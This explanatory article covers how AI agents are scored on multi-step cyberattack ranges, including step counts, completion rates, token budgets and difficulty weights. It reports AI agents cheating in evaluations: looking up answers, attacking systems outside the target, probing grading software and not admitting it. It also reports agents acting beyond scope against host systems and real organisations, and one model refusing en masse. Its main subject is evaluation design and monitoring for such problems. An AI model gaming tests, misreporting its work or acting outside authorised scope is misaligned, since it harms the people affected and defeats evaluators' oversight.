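# Scoring AI on long multi-step cyberattack tests: average steps, repeated attempts and human time

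## What a multi-step attack test measures

A cyber range is a simulated computer network that security trainers have long used to let staff practise attack and defence without harming a real organisation. Evaluators now also use ranges to test AI agents, which are language models connected to software that lets them run commands, read the results and choose what to do next. The tests measure whether an agent working alone can carry an attack through many dependent stages, from a foothold in a network to control of it. AI developers run these tests on their own models. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that has tracked the cyber capabilities of AI models since 2023, also runs them.

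Evaluators usually report how many stages a model completed on average, how many of its attempts reached the end, how far the best attempt got, and how long a human expert would need for the same job. One batch of runs can yield all four numbers, and readers may get very different impressions of the results depending on which one they see.

### From single exercises to whole networks

Before evaluators had ranges, they relied heavily on capture-the-flag (CTF) tasks, self-contained security exercises in which the player must retrieve a string of text, the flag, hidden on a vulnerable system. *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* (Ghanem, 2025), a talk on how the institute builds its tests, explains that the format is attractive because a program can grade the answer by comparing two strings, and public competitions supply the times that human players took. But players also post their solutions online,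 so the solutions may be in a model's training data. The grade is also all or nothing, so an agent that overcame every obstacle but the last gets the same zero as one that never got started.

Ghanem's larger complaint was about what the exercises leave out. A typical CTF task consists of a handful of Linux containers (lightweight simulated machines) on a flat network, where every machine can see every other. It has few false leads and requires little exploration, and hardly any tasks include realistic security monitoring. Much of a real intrusion is tedious searching, which competition designers have no reason to include. Ghanem thought evaluators should want those tedious parts, because the important bottlenecks are probably there. A range can include them, because its designers can divide the network into sections, mix operating systems, and leave a document in one section that matters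 only to someone who later reaches another. The agent then has to explore, remember what it found and turn back from dead ends.

Several results suggest that skill at isolated problems does not automatically carry over to multi-step attacks. In April 2025, Hack The Box, a security training and competition company, pitted AI teams against 403 human teams. According to Help Net Security's *HTB AI Range benchmarks the safety and limits of autonomous security agents* (2025), the AI teams solved 19 of the 20 easy challenges, about as well as the humans, but the humans far outperformed them on the final multi-step challenges. This is Hack The Box's own account, given while it was launching its AI Range product, and the models are long out of date.

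A later comparison also shows that a near-perfect CTF score does not guarantee a finished operation. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) collected public scores for Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic announced in April 2026. The model came close to the maximum on Cybench, a set of 40 professional-level CTF tasks, but finished 29.2% of its runs on CyScenarioBench, where an agent must complete a scenario from end to end. Claude Opus 4.8 finished 16.6% of its CyScenarioBench runs, and two other recent models, Gemini 3 Pro and Muse Spark, finished none. The need to chain steps may not explain the whole gap between the two tests, because the Cybench tasks are public and the scenarios may contain harder problems.

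Long attacks are difficult partly because the chances of failure compound, so an agent that almost always solves single problems can still fail most of the time at a long sequence. If an agent must pass 32 stages in a row and has an independent 95% chance at each, its chance of passing them all is 0.95^32, or about 19%. At 99% per stage, it is about 72%. These figures aren't predictions, because real agents can retry a stage or find a way around it, and real stages differ in difficulty.

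CTF tasks have also become too easy to separate the strongest models. Irregular, a security company that tests AI systems, compared two OpenAI models in September 2026, and both already did well on many individual exercises. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 100% and the older GPT-5.6 Sol scored 94% on single exercises in simulated network attack, which leaves almost no room to measure further progress.

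### The Last Ones

AISI's best-known range is "The Last Ones", a simulated corporate network of about 20 machines across 4 subnets, or sections. According to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, experts built the vulnerabilities into it by hand and arranged them in a sequence. The sequence has 32 steps, from initial reconnaissance to takeover of the whole network. AISI estimates, based on judgement rather than timed attempts, that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it.

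A step is one scored stage of the attack route that the designers laid out. When evaluators discuss limits on an agent, they sometimes use "steps" to mean turns, as AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* does. A turn is a single round in which the model issues a command and reads the output. An agent may spend many turns on one scored step, so an agent that has taken 500 turns may have completed 20 steps of the route or none.

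An attempt, or run, begins at the starting position and ends when the agent finishes or uses up its allowance. Evaluators run several attempts because a language model can behave differently each time, so one attempt may stall at a point that another gets past. An attempt counts as a full completion if it reaches the final objective, which in The Last Ones is control of the entire network.

The allowance is a token budget, which caps how many tokens the model may process in one attempt. A token is a small unit of text, often a word or part of a word. AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens per attempt on this range. An attempt of that length cost roughly $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier Anthropic model. Evaluators can also cap turns, elapsed time or money. Whichever cap they choose is part of the result, because an agent that runs out of budget halfway along the route might have gone further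 with more.

The model acts on the network through a scaffold, the software that gives it tools, memory and a working loop. An attack of this length produces far more text than a model can process at once. In a separate experiment on CTF tasks, AISI added a tool that compacted the record of earlier work so that the model could keep track of more of it. AISI and Irregular, which ran the experiment together, acknowledged that they could not precisely separate the scaffold's contribution from the model's. A range score therefore measures the model, scaffold and budget together, even when a chart is labelled with only the model's name.

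The agent starts with access to the network. Ghanem defended this choice by arguing that attackers have many ways to get in. AISI wanted to learn what an agent could do next, and whether it could turn a small foothold into wider control. Finding out whether a model could attack a company from the outside requires a different or additional test.

### The April 2026 results

In April 2026 AISI gave Claude Mythos Preview ten attempts at The Last Ones, each with a limit of 100 million tokens. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that the model completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps and finished the test in 3 of the 10 attempts. No model had finished it before. Claude Opus 4.6 came second under the same conditions, averaging 16 steps and never finishing. Mythos Preview was still improving as it approached the token limit, and AISI expected it to do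 better with a larger budget.

The same model did far better on the range than its predecessors, but it finished the range less reliably than it solved hard single exercises. It succeeded 73% of the time on AISI's expert-level CTF tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025. That success rate and its completion rate on the range come from different problems and budgets, so the gap between them only roughly indicates how much harder a long operation is.

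AISI had a second range, "Cooling Tower", with 7 steps. It simulates an attack on operational technology, the computers that control physical equipment such as industrial plant. Mythos Preview did not complete it. AISI warned that this did not show the model was weak against industrial systems, because the agent got stuck in the ordinary information technology it had to get through to reach the industrial equipment. The test therefore did not measure how well it could attack industrial systems. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer version of Mythos Preview, which AISI tested by May, finished Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts and The Last Ones in 6 of 10.

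When a test's stages depend on one another, evaluators learn nothing about an agent's ability at the stages after it stalls. They may also learn little about why it stalled. GLM-5.2, a model anyone can download and run, performed about as well as Opus 4.6 on AISI's separate exercises at every level of difficulty. On The Last Ones, it kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled, ending about level with the older Opus 4.5. AISI had only a small set of ranges to go on, and it could not tell from the trajectories whether the model lacked the technical skill for one particular step or failed to sustain a long plan. To find out, evaluators would need to examine the logs or separately test the step where the agent stopped.

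### Three true headlines from ten attempts

The ten attempts that Mythos Preview made on The Last Ones support at least three headlines, all of them accurate.

The claim "AI model gets two thirds of the way through a network attack" is based on the average, 22 of 32 steps, or 69%. An average is useful for tracking progress, particularly among models that never finish, because it distinguishes a model that stops at step 5 from one that stops at step 25. But it may not describe any actual attempt. If each of the three finished attempts counts as 32 steps, they account for 96 of the roughly 220 steps completed, and the other seven attempts averaged about 18.

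The claim "AI model finishes fewer than a third of its attempts" is based on the count of full completions. This count shows how reliable a single attempt is. It also bears most directly on whether an attacker would get what he wanted, since an attacker who wants control of the whole network gains only part of it from a run that stops at step 22. But the count doesn't distinguish an attempt that fell one step short from one that failed at the beginning. CTF grades have the same weakness on a smaller scale.

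The claim "AI model does 20 hours of expert work" combines two facts: the model completed the whole test at least once, and AISI estimates that the test would take a human expert 20 hours. Readers can understand from it how big a job the model has managed without needing technical knowledge. The claim does not mean that the model worked for 20 hours, or that it can do any job of that length. It also leaves out that the model failed to finish the job in seven in ten attempts.

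Press reports at the time described the same result accurately but with different emphasis. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Security Institute Advocates Security Best Practices After Mythos Test* reported that Mythos Preview had solved the range "in only three out of 10 attempts", and listed this among the caveats. The technology site The Decoder introduced the same three attempts by reporting that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the range from end to end. Both articles also gave the average of 22 steps and the estimate of 20 hours, so someone who read either in full could work out the whole result, but someone who saw only the words "only three" or "first" could not.

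### What the absence of defenders leaves open

The Last Ones range has no security staff who might notice an intruder and cut off access, and it lacks the defensive software that many organisations run. An agent loses nothing by triggering alerts, so one that takes the noisiest route to a step scores the same as a stealthy one. Ghanem had said that the ability to avoid detection was probably the first thing he would want to check when evaluating these risks. More than a year later, AISI still could not check it with its published ranges.

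AISI concluded from Mythos Preview's success that the model could at least attack small, weakly defended and vulnerable company systems on its own, once it had access to the network. AISI could not say for sure whether it could attack a well-defended system. The lack of defenders makes the test easier than many real networks, but the capped budget may hold the score below what the model could reach with more tokens. Nobody has measured the sizes of these opposing effects, so one cannot estimate a score for a defended network by simply lowering the test score.

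Some evidence suggests that a model's skill at hiding does not rise with its skill at attacking. In the September 2026 comparison, Irregular found that GPT-6 Astra scored 52% on evasion exercises and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 51%, although Astra did better elsewhere. The finding is suggestive at best, because it comes from single exercises and only two models. Still, it is a reason not to assume that a model that completes more steps on an unmonitored network would go unnoticed on a monitored one.

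AISI has since built harder ranges, including Zero Energy, a hardened network that two OpenAI models solved in results published in December 2026. Its machines ran automated protection, but it still had no security operations centre and no human or AI responders, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* quotes Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre as saying that those results do not provide evidence "that a model could evade a capable security operations team".

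## Dividing an attack into steps and giving credit for them

Before a model attempts a range, the designers must decide what counts as a step, how to detect that an agent has completed one, and whether the steps must come in order. They also decide what credit to give an agent that finds a route they did not plan, and whether hard steps count for more than easy ones. Each of these decisions can change a model's score even when its abilities stay the same, so a score such as 22 steps out of 32 is hard to interpret without knowing what the designers decided.

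### What counts as a step

Designers usually define a step by its result and leave the method to the agent. In *Do Agents Dream of Root Shells?*, Al-Kaswan, Plotnikov and colleagues (2026) divided ten CTF challenges into checkpoints based on walkthroughs that human players had published. A checkpoint might be identifying a service, recovering a password or gaining control of an account, and an agent earns it whichever tool it uses. In early trials no agent finished any of the ten challenges, so a pass-or-fail grade would have given every model zero. With checkpoints, the ten models tested averaged between 5% and 35%.

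Other tests give an agent credit for each machine it takes over. *AgentCyberRange* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) uses eight simulated company networks with 156 machines. Of these, 43 lie on an attack route, and the rest are decoys or supporting services. (The published single-attempt success rates are all multiples of 1/41, which suggests that the scoring covered 41 targets rather than 43.) A machine is a coarser unit than a checkpoint, because an agent may have to get through several stages to take one over, and it earns nothing for stopping just short. In one network, agents took over a server but failed to search it properly for the information that led to the next machine. The machine count includes that server but doesn't show how close they came to taking over the next machine.

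The amount of work in a step varies because designers choose different units. One step is a seventh of the route on AISI's Cooling Tower range and a thirty-second of the route on The Last Ones, and neither fraction measures how hard the step was. Step totals are therefore comparable only within one version of one range.

Partial credit is older than these ranges. According to Al-Kaswan and colleagues, PentestGPT, a 2024 project on using language models for authorised security testing, graded models on detailed subtasks within each target. Cybench used subtasks both to grade in finer detail and to guide the agent through a challenge. This guidance affects how scores should be read, because an agent that receives the subtasks one by one learns part of the route from the questions. A survey, *LLM agents security duality* (2026), calls the general measure the progress rate, which is the fraction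 of predefined milestones that an agent completes in a long chain. The 69% average on The Last Ones is a progress rate.

An invented example shows how much the score depends on where the designer separates one step from the next. Suppose a route has four steps: searching the network, breaking into a server, gaining full control of it, and reaching the final target. The search is easy and the rest is hard. Agent A completes the search in every attempt and never gets further. Agent B does nothing in seven of its ten attempts, perhaps because it refuses the task, and completes the route in the other three. The designer then splits the search into four smaller steps and changes nothing else.

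| | Route with 4 steps | Same route with 7 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Agent A, average | 1 of 4 (25%) | 4 of 7 (57%) |
| Agent B, average | 1.2 of 4 (30%) | 2.1 of 7 (30%) |

Agent A's score more than doubled and overtook Agent B's, even though neither agent did anything different. If the designer had split the final stage into four instead, Agent A's score would have fallen to 1 of 7, or 14%. Evaluators can guard against such misreadings by publishing how many attempts reached each step, so readers can see whether an agent earned its credit on one easy stretch.

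### Detecting a completed step

The simplest way to check whether an agent has completed a step is to hide a flag, a secret string that the agent should be able to get only by completing that step. *RangeFactory* (2026) describes RangeBench, a set of 1,148 simulated networks with a private objective on each vulnerable machine. An agent must reach three objectives in turn, and the evaluators can grade each one automatically. But having a flag doesn't prove that the agent completed the step, because it may have found the string somewhere else.

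Evaluators can also inspect the state of the system. In AgentCyberRange, the agent must write a small file on every machine it takes over, and a program regularly checks for that file. If a task requires full administrator control, the file must go in a folder that only an administrator can write to, so evaluators can distinguish partial from full control. An agent that took over a machine but didn't leave the file would get no credit.

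Liu and colleagues used a stricter check for a separate set of tests, in which agents had to find and exploit 110 flaws in 15 web applications. Their program first checks that the attack had a real effect, such as reading a random string planted in a database, and then that the agent attacked the part of the application named in the reference list. Without the second check, an agent could earn credit for one flaw by exploiting another of the same type.

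Some steps, such as working out which service is worth attacking, leave no flag or file behind and show up only in the transcript, the full log of the agent's reasoning, commands and results. For their ten CTF challenges, Al-Kaswan and colleagues had one language model summarise each transcript and another mark every checkpoint as passed or failed. To test this method, they had people grade 60 transcripts by hand, with two graders per transcript. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. The human graders averaged 0.78 with one another, and the best pair of models reached 0.72 with the humans.

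However, the choice of model mattered a great deal. Every pairing that used Grok 4.1 Fast to write the summaries scored below zero, even when the same judge had done well with another model's summaries. The researchers suspect that weak summaries lost or distorted the technical evidence before the judge saw it. Automatic grading saves time, since the models needed a few minutes for each transcript and a practised human needed up to an hour. But the best result is based on 60 transcripts from three agents, so an evaluator who uses different models or a much longer test would need to repeat the comparison with human graders.

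### Order and unplanned routes

On some ranges, agents must complete the steps in order because of how the network is connected. In RangeBench, an agent can reach the deeper machines only from those it has already taken over, and evaluators credit the second objective only if the agent has already reached the first. They can therefore compare success at one, two and three stages within the same run. Each agent had 300 turns and one hour per network. Even with extra information about the task, the best model failed to reach the end of nearly half the networks.

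If agents can skip steps, evaluators need a rule for measuring progress. Suppose an agent completes the first three steps of a ten-step route, then finds a shortcut to step 9 and completes it. It has completed four steps, but the furthest step it reached is the ninth. Evaluators can reasonably use either number, as long as they use the same one for every model and say which it is.

Liu and colleagues ask the agent to take over as many machines as it can on their company networks, without requiring a fixed sequence of steps. They tell it that getting ordinary access to more machines usually scores higher than getting full control of one. A technically strong agent may still score badly if it ignores this advice, so the score partly reflects how well the agent follows the scoring rule.

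Irregular's *CyScenarioBench* tests agents on end-to-end scenarios, each laid out as an attack tree, a diagram that branches wherever an attacker could choose between courses of action. The designers annotate each point on the tree with the abilities it requires and the conditions that must already hold. They can then test a single task, one branch or a full campaign with several possible paths. They also record how an agent goes wrong, for example by choosing the wrong branch, planning its way into a dead end or losing track of what it has already changed.

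Evaluators can learn more about why an agent failed from an attack tree than from a count of captured machines. The count depends less on the designers' foresight, because a file on a captured machine earns credit however the agent reached it, whereas a tree contains only the branches its designers thought of. Irregular describes what it records at each point but gives no rule for combining those records into a score, so an overall completion rate conveys little of that detail.

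Evaluators sometimes have to judge a route or finding that nobody planned. Al-Kaswan and colleagues recommend a separate sequence of checkpoints for each valid route, although each of their own challenges had only one. In Liu and colleagues' web application tests, agents found real flaws missing from the reference list, including a previously unknown one in ComfyUI, a widely used program for AI-generated media. The researchers checked such findings by hand and kept them separate from the main score. This keeps the score comparable between models, since nobody knows how many unlisted flaws exist. However, they acknowledge that automatic checks may undercount partial progress and valid alternative routes. Some newer ranges have no planned route and need a different scoring method.

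An agent may also take an unplanned route that leads outside the test. *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026) describes an attacking agent that could not reach its intended targets and attacked the systems hosting the range instead. In one experiment, it read the defending agent's instructions, which contained administrator passwords. Credit for such a shortcut would reflect how carefully the researchers had set up their computers, rather than how well the agent could attack the simulated organisation. The researchers afterwards put the two agents on separate machines and concluded that AI agents need the same written limits on scope as human testers.

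### Equal weights and difficulty weights

Most step counts give every step the same weight. Equal weights are easy to check, and designers don't have to judge how hard each step is. But reading a document then counts as much as breaking into a well-protected server, and a designer can raise a score by splitting an easy stage into more steps.

Difficulty weights can remove that problem. In the invented example, suppose the search is worth 1 point and each of the three harder stages is worth 5, for a total of 16. Agent A scores 1 of 16, or about 6%. Its score doesn't change if the search is split into four steps worth a quarter of a point each. This works only if the designer divides the original point among the new steps and the difficulty ratings are sensible.

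Irregular has proposed a method for making those judgements. Irregular's *Introducing SOLVE+* sets out version 0.5 of a system for rating the difficulty of attack scenarios. SOLVE+ rates tests rather than models, and the authors of a test do the scoring once, before any model attempts it. They consider six capabilities:

- vulnerability research, which means finding flaws in software
- exploit development, which means turning a flaw into a working attack
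- intelligence gathering and reconnaissance
- operational security, which means staying hidden from defenders
- social engineering, which means manipulating people
- planning, orchestration and operational diversity, which means holding a long operation together across different tools and environments

The authors score planning once for the whole scenario and the other five capabilities separately for each step. They divide the capabilities into 21 sub-capabilities, each with a table describing what a given score looks like in practice. For intelligence gathering, they judge how large an area the attacker must search, how hard the information is to find and how hard it is to use. The weighted average of these judgements is the capability's score, from 0 to 10.

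The next stage combines the capability scores into a score for the step:

step score = ln(sum of e^c − (n − 1))

Here c is the score for each capability, n is the number of capabilities (five) and ln is the natural logarithm. For example, a step might score 3.0 for exploit development, 1.9 for operational security and 0 for the other three. The exponentials of the first two scores are about 20.1 and 6.7, and each zero adds 1, for a total of about 29.8. Subtracting 4 leaves 25.8, and the logarithm of 25.8 is about 3.2. When a step needs only one capability, subtracting 4 cancels the 1s from the four zeros, so the step keeps that capability's score.

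If a step requires two capabilities that each score 3.0, the step scores 3.7, well below their sum of 6. Irregular reasons that each point on the scale represents a roughly exponential increase in difficulty, so the hardest part of a step should largely determine its score. An additional requirement, such as staying hidden, raises the score a little.

The same formula combines the steps into a scenario, with planning added at the end:

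scenario score = planning score ÷ 5 + ln(sum of e^s − (n − 1))

This time s is the score for each step and n is the number of steps. Dividing the planning score by 5 caps its contribution at two points. Irregular calls this limit its current best estimate.

Irregular worked through a ten-step scenario published by MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, and modelled on APT29, a hacking group widely attributed to Russia's foreign intelligence service. The hardest step, moving from one machine to another, scored 3.4. Collecting data from the first machine and sending it out scored 3.0, and a later collection step scored 0.8. Planning scored 4.2, which added 0.84 to the total of 5.4. This implies that the ten steps together contributed about 4.6.

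On Irregular's scale, a task scoring below 4 is easy enough for a newcomer to security research, and one scoring from 4.0 to 6.9 requires an experienced researcher. Every step of the APT29 scenario is rated easy, but the scenario as a whole is rated medium. The formula therefore roughly accounts for the added difficulty of completing many manageable steps in a row.

SOLVE+ is less sensitive than a plain count to the splitting of easy stages, but splitting can still raise the score. Leaving planning aside, a scenario with one step at 5.0 and another at 1.0 scores 5.01, and splitting the easy step into four steps that each score 1.0 raises this only to 5.05. Splitting a lone step of 3.0 into four that each still score 3.0 would raise the total to about 4.3. For the total to stay at 3.0, each of the four would have to score about 1.8. Irregular recommends dividing a scenario so that each step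 centres on one main capability, which gives designers some reason not to split a simple search into many steps.

An evaluator who wanted to weight a model's results by these difficulty scores would also have to choose a scale. If the scores themselves were the weights, the step that scored 3.4 in the APT29 scenario would count for about four times as much as the step that scored 0.8. If the weights were e^s − 1, the amount each step adds inside the formula, it would count for about 24 times as much. Two evaluators could therefore agree on how hard every step is and still give the same attempt very different scores.

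All of these weights depend on judgements of how hard a task is for people. Irregular chose human difficulty because difficulty for models is a less established concept, but it acknowledges that the scale is subjective. It requires a second reviewer to check the scores before it uses a new scenario. A human scale also stays the same as models improve. If evaluators set the weights by how often current models succeed, they would have to change them with each new generation, and scores from different years would not be comparable.

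The drawback is that models may struggle with different things from people. Liu and colleagues investigated this by giving OpenAI's GPT-5.5 hints and measuring how much they helped. On the web application tests, its average success rate rose from 16% to 32% when the prompt told it which pages contained flaws, and telling it the type of flaw as well added only one percentage point. On the company networks, a map of the network raised the rate only from 32% to 33%, but a list of the specific weaknesses raised it to 46%. Much of the difficulty for this model was evidently in finding the flaws, which a rating based on how hard they are for a person to exploit could easily miss.

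### False credit

An agent can satisfy the condition for a step without doing what the step was meant to test. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) searched the transcripts of its own evaluations and published several examples in late 2025. On Cybench, GPT-5 solved challenges three times by finding the answer or a walkthrough online, and o3, an earlier OpenAI model, did so once. CAISI also found that agents had discovered a solution accidentally left in a configuration file.

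Checks on the state of a system have a different weakness, since a model can produce the required state without carrying out the intended attack. In another CAISI test, GPT-4o had to make a server stop responding by exploiting a particular software flaw. It overwhelmed the server with data instead, and the grading program recorded a success because it checked only whether the server was responding.

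False credit is harder to correct when steps depend on one another. If an agent finds the password for step 5 in a leftover file, it may then complete steps 6 to 10 legitimately. Subtracting only step 5 would leave it with credit for steps it might never have reached, but subtracting all six would ignore the skill it showed in steps 6 to 10.

Loopholes also distort comparisons between models. NIST (2025), the standards agency that houses CAISI, points out that they in effect penalise models that stick more closely to the intent of the instructions. The measurement is wrong whether or not a model meant to deceive anyone.

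In July 2026, AISI reported that it had found cheating in all of its capability evaluations. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* defines cheating as an action that is outside the task's scope or against its rules, and that reaches the goal through a shortcut the task should not permit. On AISI's CTF tasks, every model it checked tried to cheat at least some of the time. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reported that there were five models and that GPT-5.4's cheating rate was 14.1%. Agents searched the internet for solutions, attacked systems that were not the target and probed the evaluation software for the answer. More capable models did not cheat consistently more or less often than weaker ones.

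These figures count attempts to cheat, most of which probably fail. CAISI found that successful cheating was relatively rare on most of its tests, while attempts were much more common. For example, all the models it examined tried guessing flags on Cybench, but none guessed correctly. AISI manually reviews transcripts for all the capability evaluations it publishes and, to the best of its knowledge, no undetected cheating has inflated those results. This offers some reassurance, though reviewers may have missed some cheating. Cheating can also invalidate an entire evaluation, and AISI notes that it significantly affected an assessment of GPT-5.6 Sol by METR, an organisation that measures how long a task AI models can complete.

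Asking an agent whether it cheated is not a reliable check. The models that AISI questioned did not consistently admit to cheating, and described it as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning often didn't mention it either, so reviewers have to examine an agent's actions as well as its written output.

Transcripts are usually too long and too numerous for people to read them all, and CAISI warns that spot checks may miss infrequent behaviour. CAISI (2025) therefore had three language models score each transcript for signs of cheating and combined their scores. People then confirmed each case of successful cheating that CAISI reported. AISI also used a language model to flag suspicious actions, and repeatedly refined this monitor to reduce false alarms. AISI treats the resulting rates as lower bounds because the monitor may still miss some cases.

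Evaluators also need to monitor agents during a run, because a review afterwards is too late to prevent harm. On 28 July 2026, a week after AISI published its findings on cheating, its security team noticed unusual data transfers leaving its research systems during a routine cyber evaluation. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents had taken sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations.

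### Lost credit

Scores can also be too low. An agent may refuse the task, fail to use its tools properly or run into a fault in the test, and the grading program records each of these as a failure. AISI's *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* describes a review of 6,390 attempts by nine models at 71 CTF tasks. One model, anonymised as B4, did not engage with the task in at least 30% of its attempts.

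The reviewers read a sample of failed attempts and noticed refusals. They then plotted the length of every transcript and saw that about 30% of B4's transcripts had roughly 800 messages. In those transcripts, 95% of B4's messages were variations of an apology for being unable to comply. B4 had often entered these apologies through the flag submission tool, which it used 60,000 times in 710 attempts. The reviewers confirmed the pattern with keyword searches and found that another model, B5, had triggered a usage-policy warning in 31% of its transcripts. AISI could not tell how many more tasks B4 would have solved if it had tried them all.

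Evaluators have to decide whether a refusal counts as a zero. Liu and colleagues excluded 12 runs in which Claude Opus 4.7 stopped for safety reasons. This choice can change a score as much as a real difference between models. If an agent completes 20 steps in each of seven attempts and refuses the other three, it averages 20 steps if the refusals are excluded and 14 if they count as zeros. The higher average is a better estimate of what the model could do if somebody got around its refusals, and the lower one of what a user would get from the model as it stands.

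Software faults distort scores more on a range than on a single exercise, because a fault at one step can block all the later ones. If a machine crashes at step 12, every agent will stop there, and step 12 will look too hard for the models. The software that runs AgentCyberRange therefore records how each run ended, so researchers can tell a failed attack from a timeout or a failed login to the model.

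Some faults do more harm than lowering a score. In one run of DeepRed, a CTF test by Al-Kaswan and colleagues, the target machine shut down but the agent kept going. It scanned the local network and began probing other systems before the researchers stopped it. A grade for that run would have shown only that the challenge was unfinished.

AISI recommends that evaluators seek evidence that a test measured what they intended, check this in more than one way, and publish the results of these checks with the scores.

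## Setting the token budget

An agent that runs out of tokens gets the same score as an agent that got stuck at the same point. Suppose two agents attempt a range with a cap of 10 million tokens, and both end at step 12. Agent C got there after 2 million tokens and spent the other 8 million repeating commands that never worked. Agent D ran out of tokens just after completing step 12. A larger budget would probably help Agent D but not Agent C.

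Evaluators can tell the two apart with a curve that shows the score at every budget up to the cap.

### Plotting the score against tokens

The log of a run records how many tokens the model had processed when it completed each step, so evaluators can find the average score at a smaller budget by counting the steps each run had completed by that point and taking the mean. In February, METR (2026) applied the same idea to pass-or-fail software tasks, counting a run as a failure if it had not finished by a given token count. Claude Opus 4.5's performance in one scaffold had not clearly levelled off by 8 million tokens, so METR repeated the measurement with 32 million.

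Researchers can score many budgets from one set of long runs by cutting the runs off at different points. But this is equivalent to setting a smaller budget only if the agent would behave the same way in both cases, as METR (2026) pointed out in a July survey of capability measures. An agent that knows it has 5 million tokens may skip a slow search that it would start if it had 100 million. METR does not know how large this effect is in practice.

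The token axis is usually logarithmic, so each tenfold increase takes up the same width on the chart. On AISI's cyber tasks, success rises by roughly the same amount each time the budget doubles, so the results form a straight line on this axis. The line can obscure how many more tokens each further gain requires. Going from 50 to 100 million tokens adds about as much success as going from 10 to 20 million, but takes five times as many extra tokens.

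If the curve is still rising at the cap, the score is a lower bound on what the model could do with more tokens. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, used a simple rule to decide whether a curve had levelled off:

growth at the cap = (score at the cap − score at half the cap) ÷ log₁₀(2)

Growth is measured in percentage points per tenfold increase in tokens, and anything below 1 point is classed as weak. For example, a model that averages 16 of 32 steps at 50 million tokens and 17 at 100 million has gained 3.1 points from doubling its tokens. Dividing by 0.301, the base-10 logarithm of 2, gives about 10 points per tenfold increase, so the model's score is still rising.

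On a range with few runs, this rule makes it hard for a curve to count as flat. With five runs of 32 steps, one extra step in one run raises the average by 1/160, or about 0.6 points. If that happens in the second half of the budget, the average grows by about 2 points per tenfold increase in tokens. That is above the threshold, so the curve counts as "still rising".

By this rule, three of the five models with results on The Last Ones were still improving at 100 million tokens. The oldest, Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the newest, Mythos Preview, had levelled off. McFadyen and colleagues think the reasons differ. Sonnet 4.5 seems to have reached the limit of its ability early, while Mythos Preview was already completing most of the steps. AISI's April report had described Mythos Preview as still improving near the token limit, but the newer result is for a later version of the model and comes from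 five runs rather than ten.

A curve can also flatten because something else, such as a limit on turns or elapsed time, ended the runs while the agent still had plenty of tokens. Evaluators need to check why each run ended before they conclude that a larger token budget would not help.

### What larger budgets revealed

Until late 2025, evaluators had little reason to pay for very long runs, because many models soon lost track of their work or failed to recover from mistakes. In March 2026, AISI and Irregular published evidence that this had changed for cyber tasks. Each tested older and newer models on some of its own private tasks. AISI allowed 50 million tokens per attempt, and Irregular 1,000 turns.

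They found that recent models benefited from token budgets 10 to 50 times larger than was usual in the field. Older models also improved, but by less. The models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens, so an evaluator who stopped at 10 million would have concluded that the models couldn't solve those tasks.

Individual runs were fairly cheap, but the total becomes large because evaluators need many tasks and several attempts at each. At AISI's limit, a run cost about $10 on average and always less than $60. Irregular's average cost per run ranged from under $1 on easier challenges to $20 on medium and most hard ones, and approached $100 on a few hard ones.

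AISI and Irregular had enough runs to show that success rises with budget, but too few to estimate success rates precisely. More runs could shift the curves and the points where they level off. They also could not separate the scaffold's contribution from the model's. Still, models with the same type of scaffold gained different amounts from extra tokens, which suggests that the ability to use a large budget depends at least partly on the model.

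*More compute, more capability*, AISI's broader follow-up study from mid-2026, reports that no tested model finished The Last Ones on a budget below 30 million tokens. With a cap of 10 million, even the models that could finish with more tokens would therefore have recorded no full completions. A budget of 30 million doesn't make success likely either, since Mythos Preview failed to finish most of its April attempts with 100 million.

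The study also compared the tokens agents needed with the time a skilled human would need. For each of 78 of its own CTF tasks and 211 software tasks from METR, AISI took the successful run that used the fewest tokens. Token use rose as a power of human time, with a fitted exponent of roughly 0.7 to 1.0. A task that takes a person ten times as long therefore needs about five times as many tokens at an exponent of 0.7, and ten times as many at an exponent of 1.

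AISI also gives round figures of thousands of tokens for a one-minute task, millions for an hour and billions for a week. These are best read loosely, because an exponent of 1 implies that a one-hour task needs 60 times as many tokens as a one-minute task, while the round figures suggest about a thousand times as many.

Individual tasks vary a lot around the trend, and AISI has tested it only in cyber and software engineering. The data also include only tasks that some agent solved, so they leave out long tasks that would have needed more tokens than the cap allowed. This could make the fitted trend less steep than the true one. Even so, the trend implies that if evaluators give every task the same budget, agents will run out of tokens on the longest tasks first, so the budget affects estimates of the length of task a model can complete.

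Newer models generally gain more from a larger budget. McFadyen and colleagues, most of them at AISI, separated this gain into three parts: solving harder tasks, solving the same tasks more consistently, and using fewer tokens for each solution. They counted a task as within a model's reach only if the model solved it at least twice, so that one lucky run would not be enough. Most of the improvement between generations came from harder tasks and greater consistency, while token savings varied between tests. However, AISI found that newer models did worse than their predecessors on roughly 10% to 30% of tasks, depending on the test suite.

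### Where extra tokens did little

McFadyen and colleagues ran six OpenAI and Anthropic models on five other tests to find out whether these gains extended beyond cybersecurity. Each model made ten attempts at each task, five with feedback on its answers and five without. Attempts were capped at 5 to 30 million tokens, depending on the test. Models could submit up to 999 answers per attempt, and the scaffold summarised earlier work when the record grew too long. For cybersecurity, the researchers reused AISI's results from ten models on 71 CTF tasks and five models on The Last Ones. All ten models were still improving on the CTF tasks at 50 million tokens.

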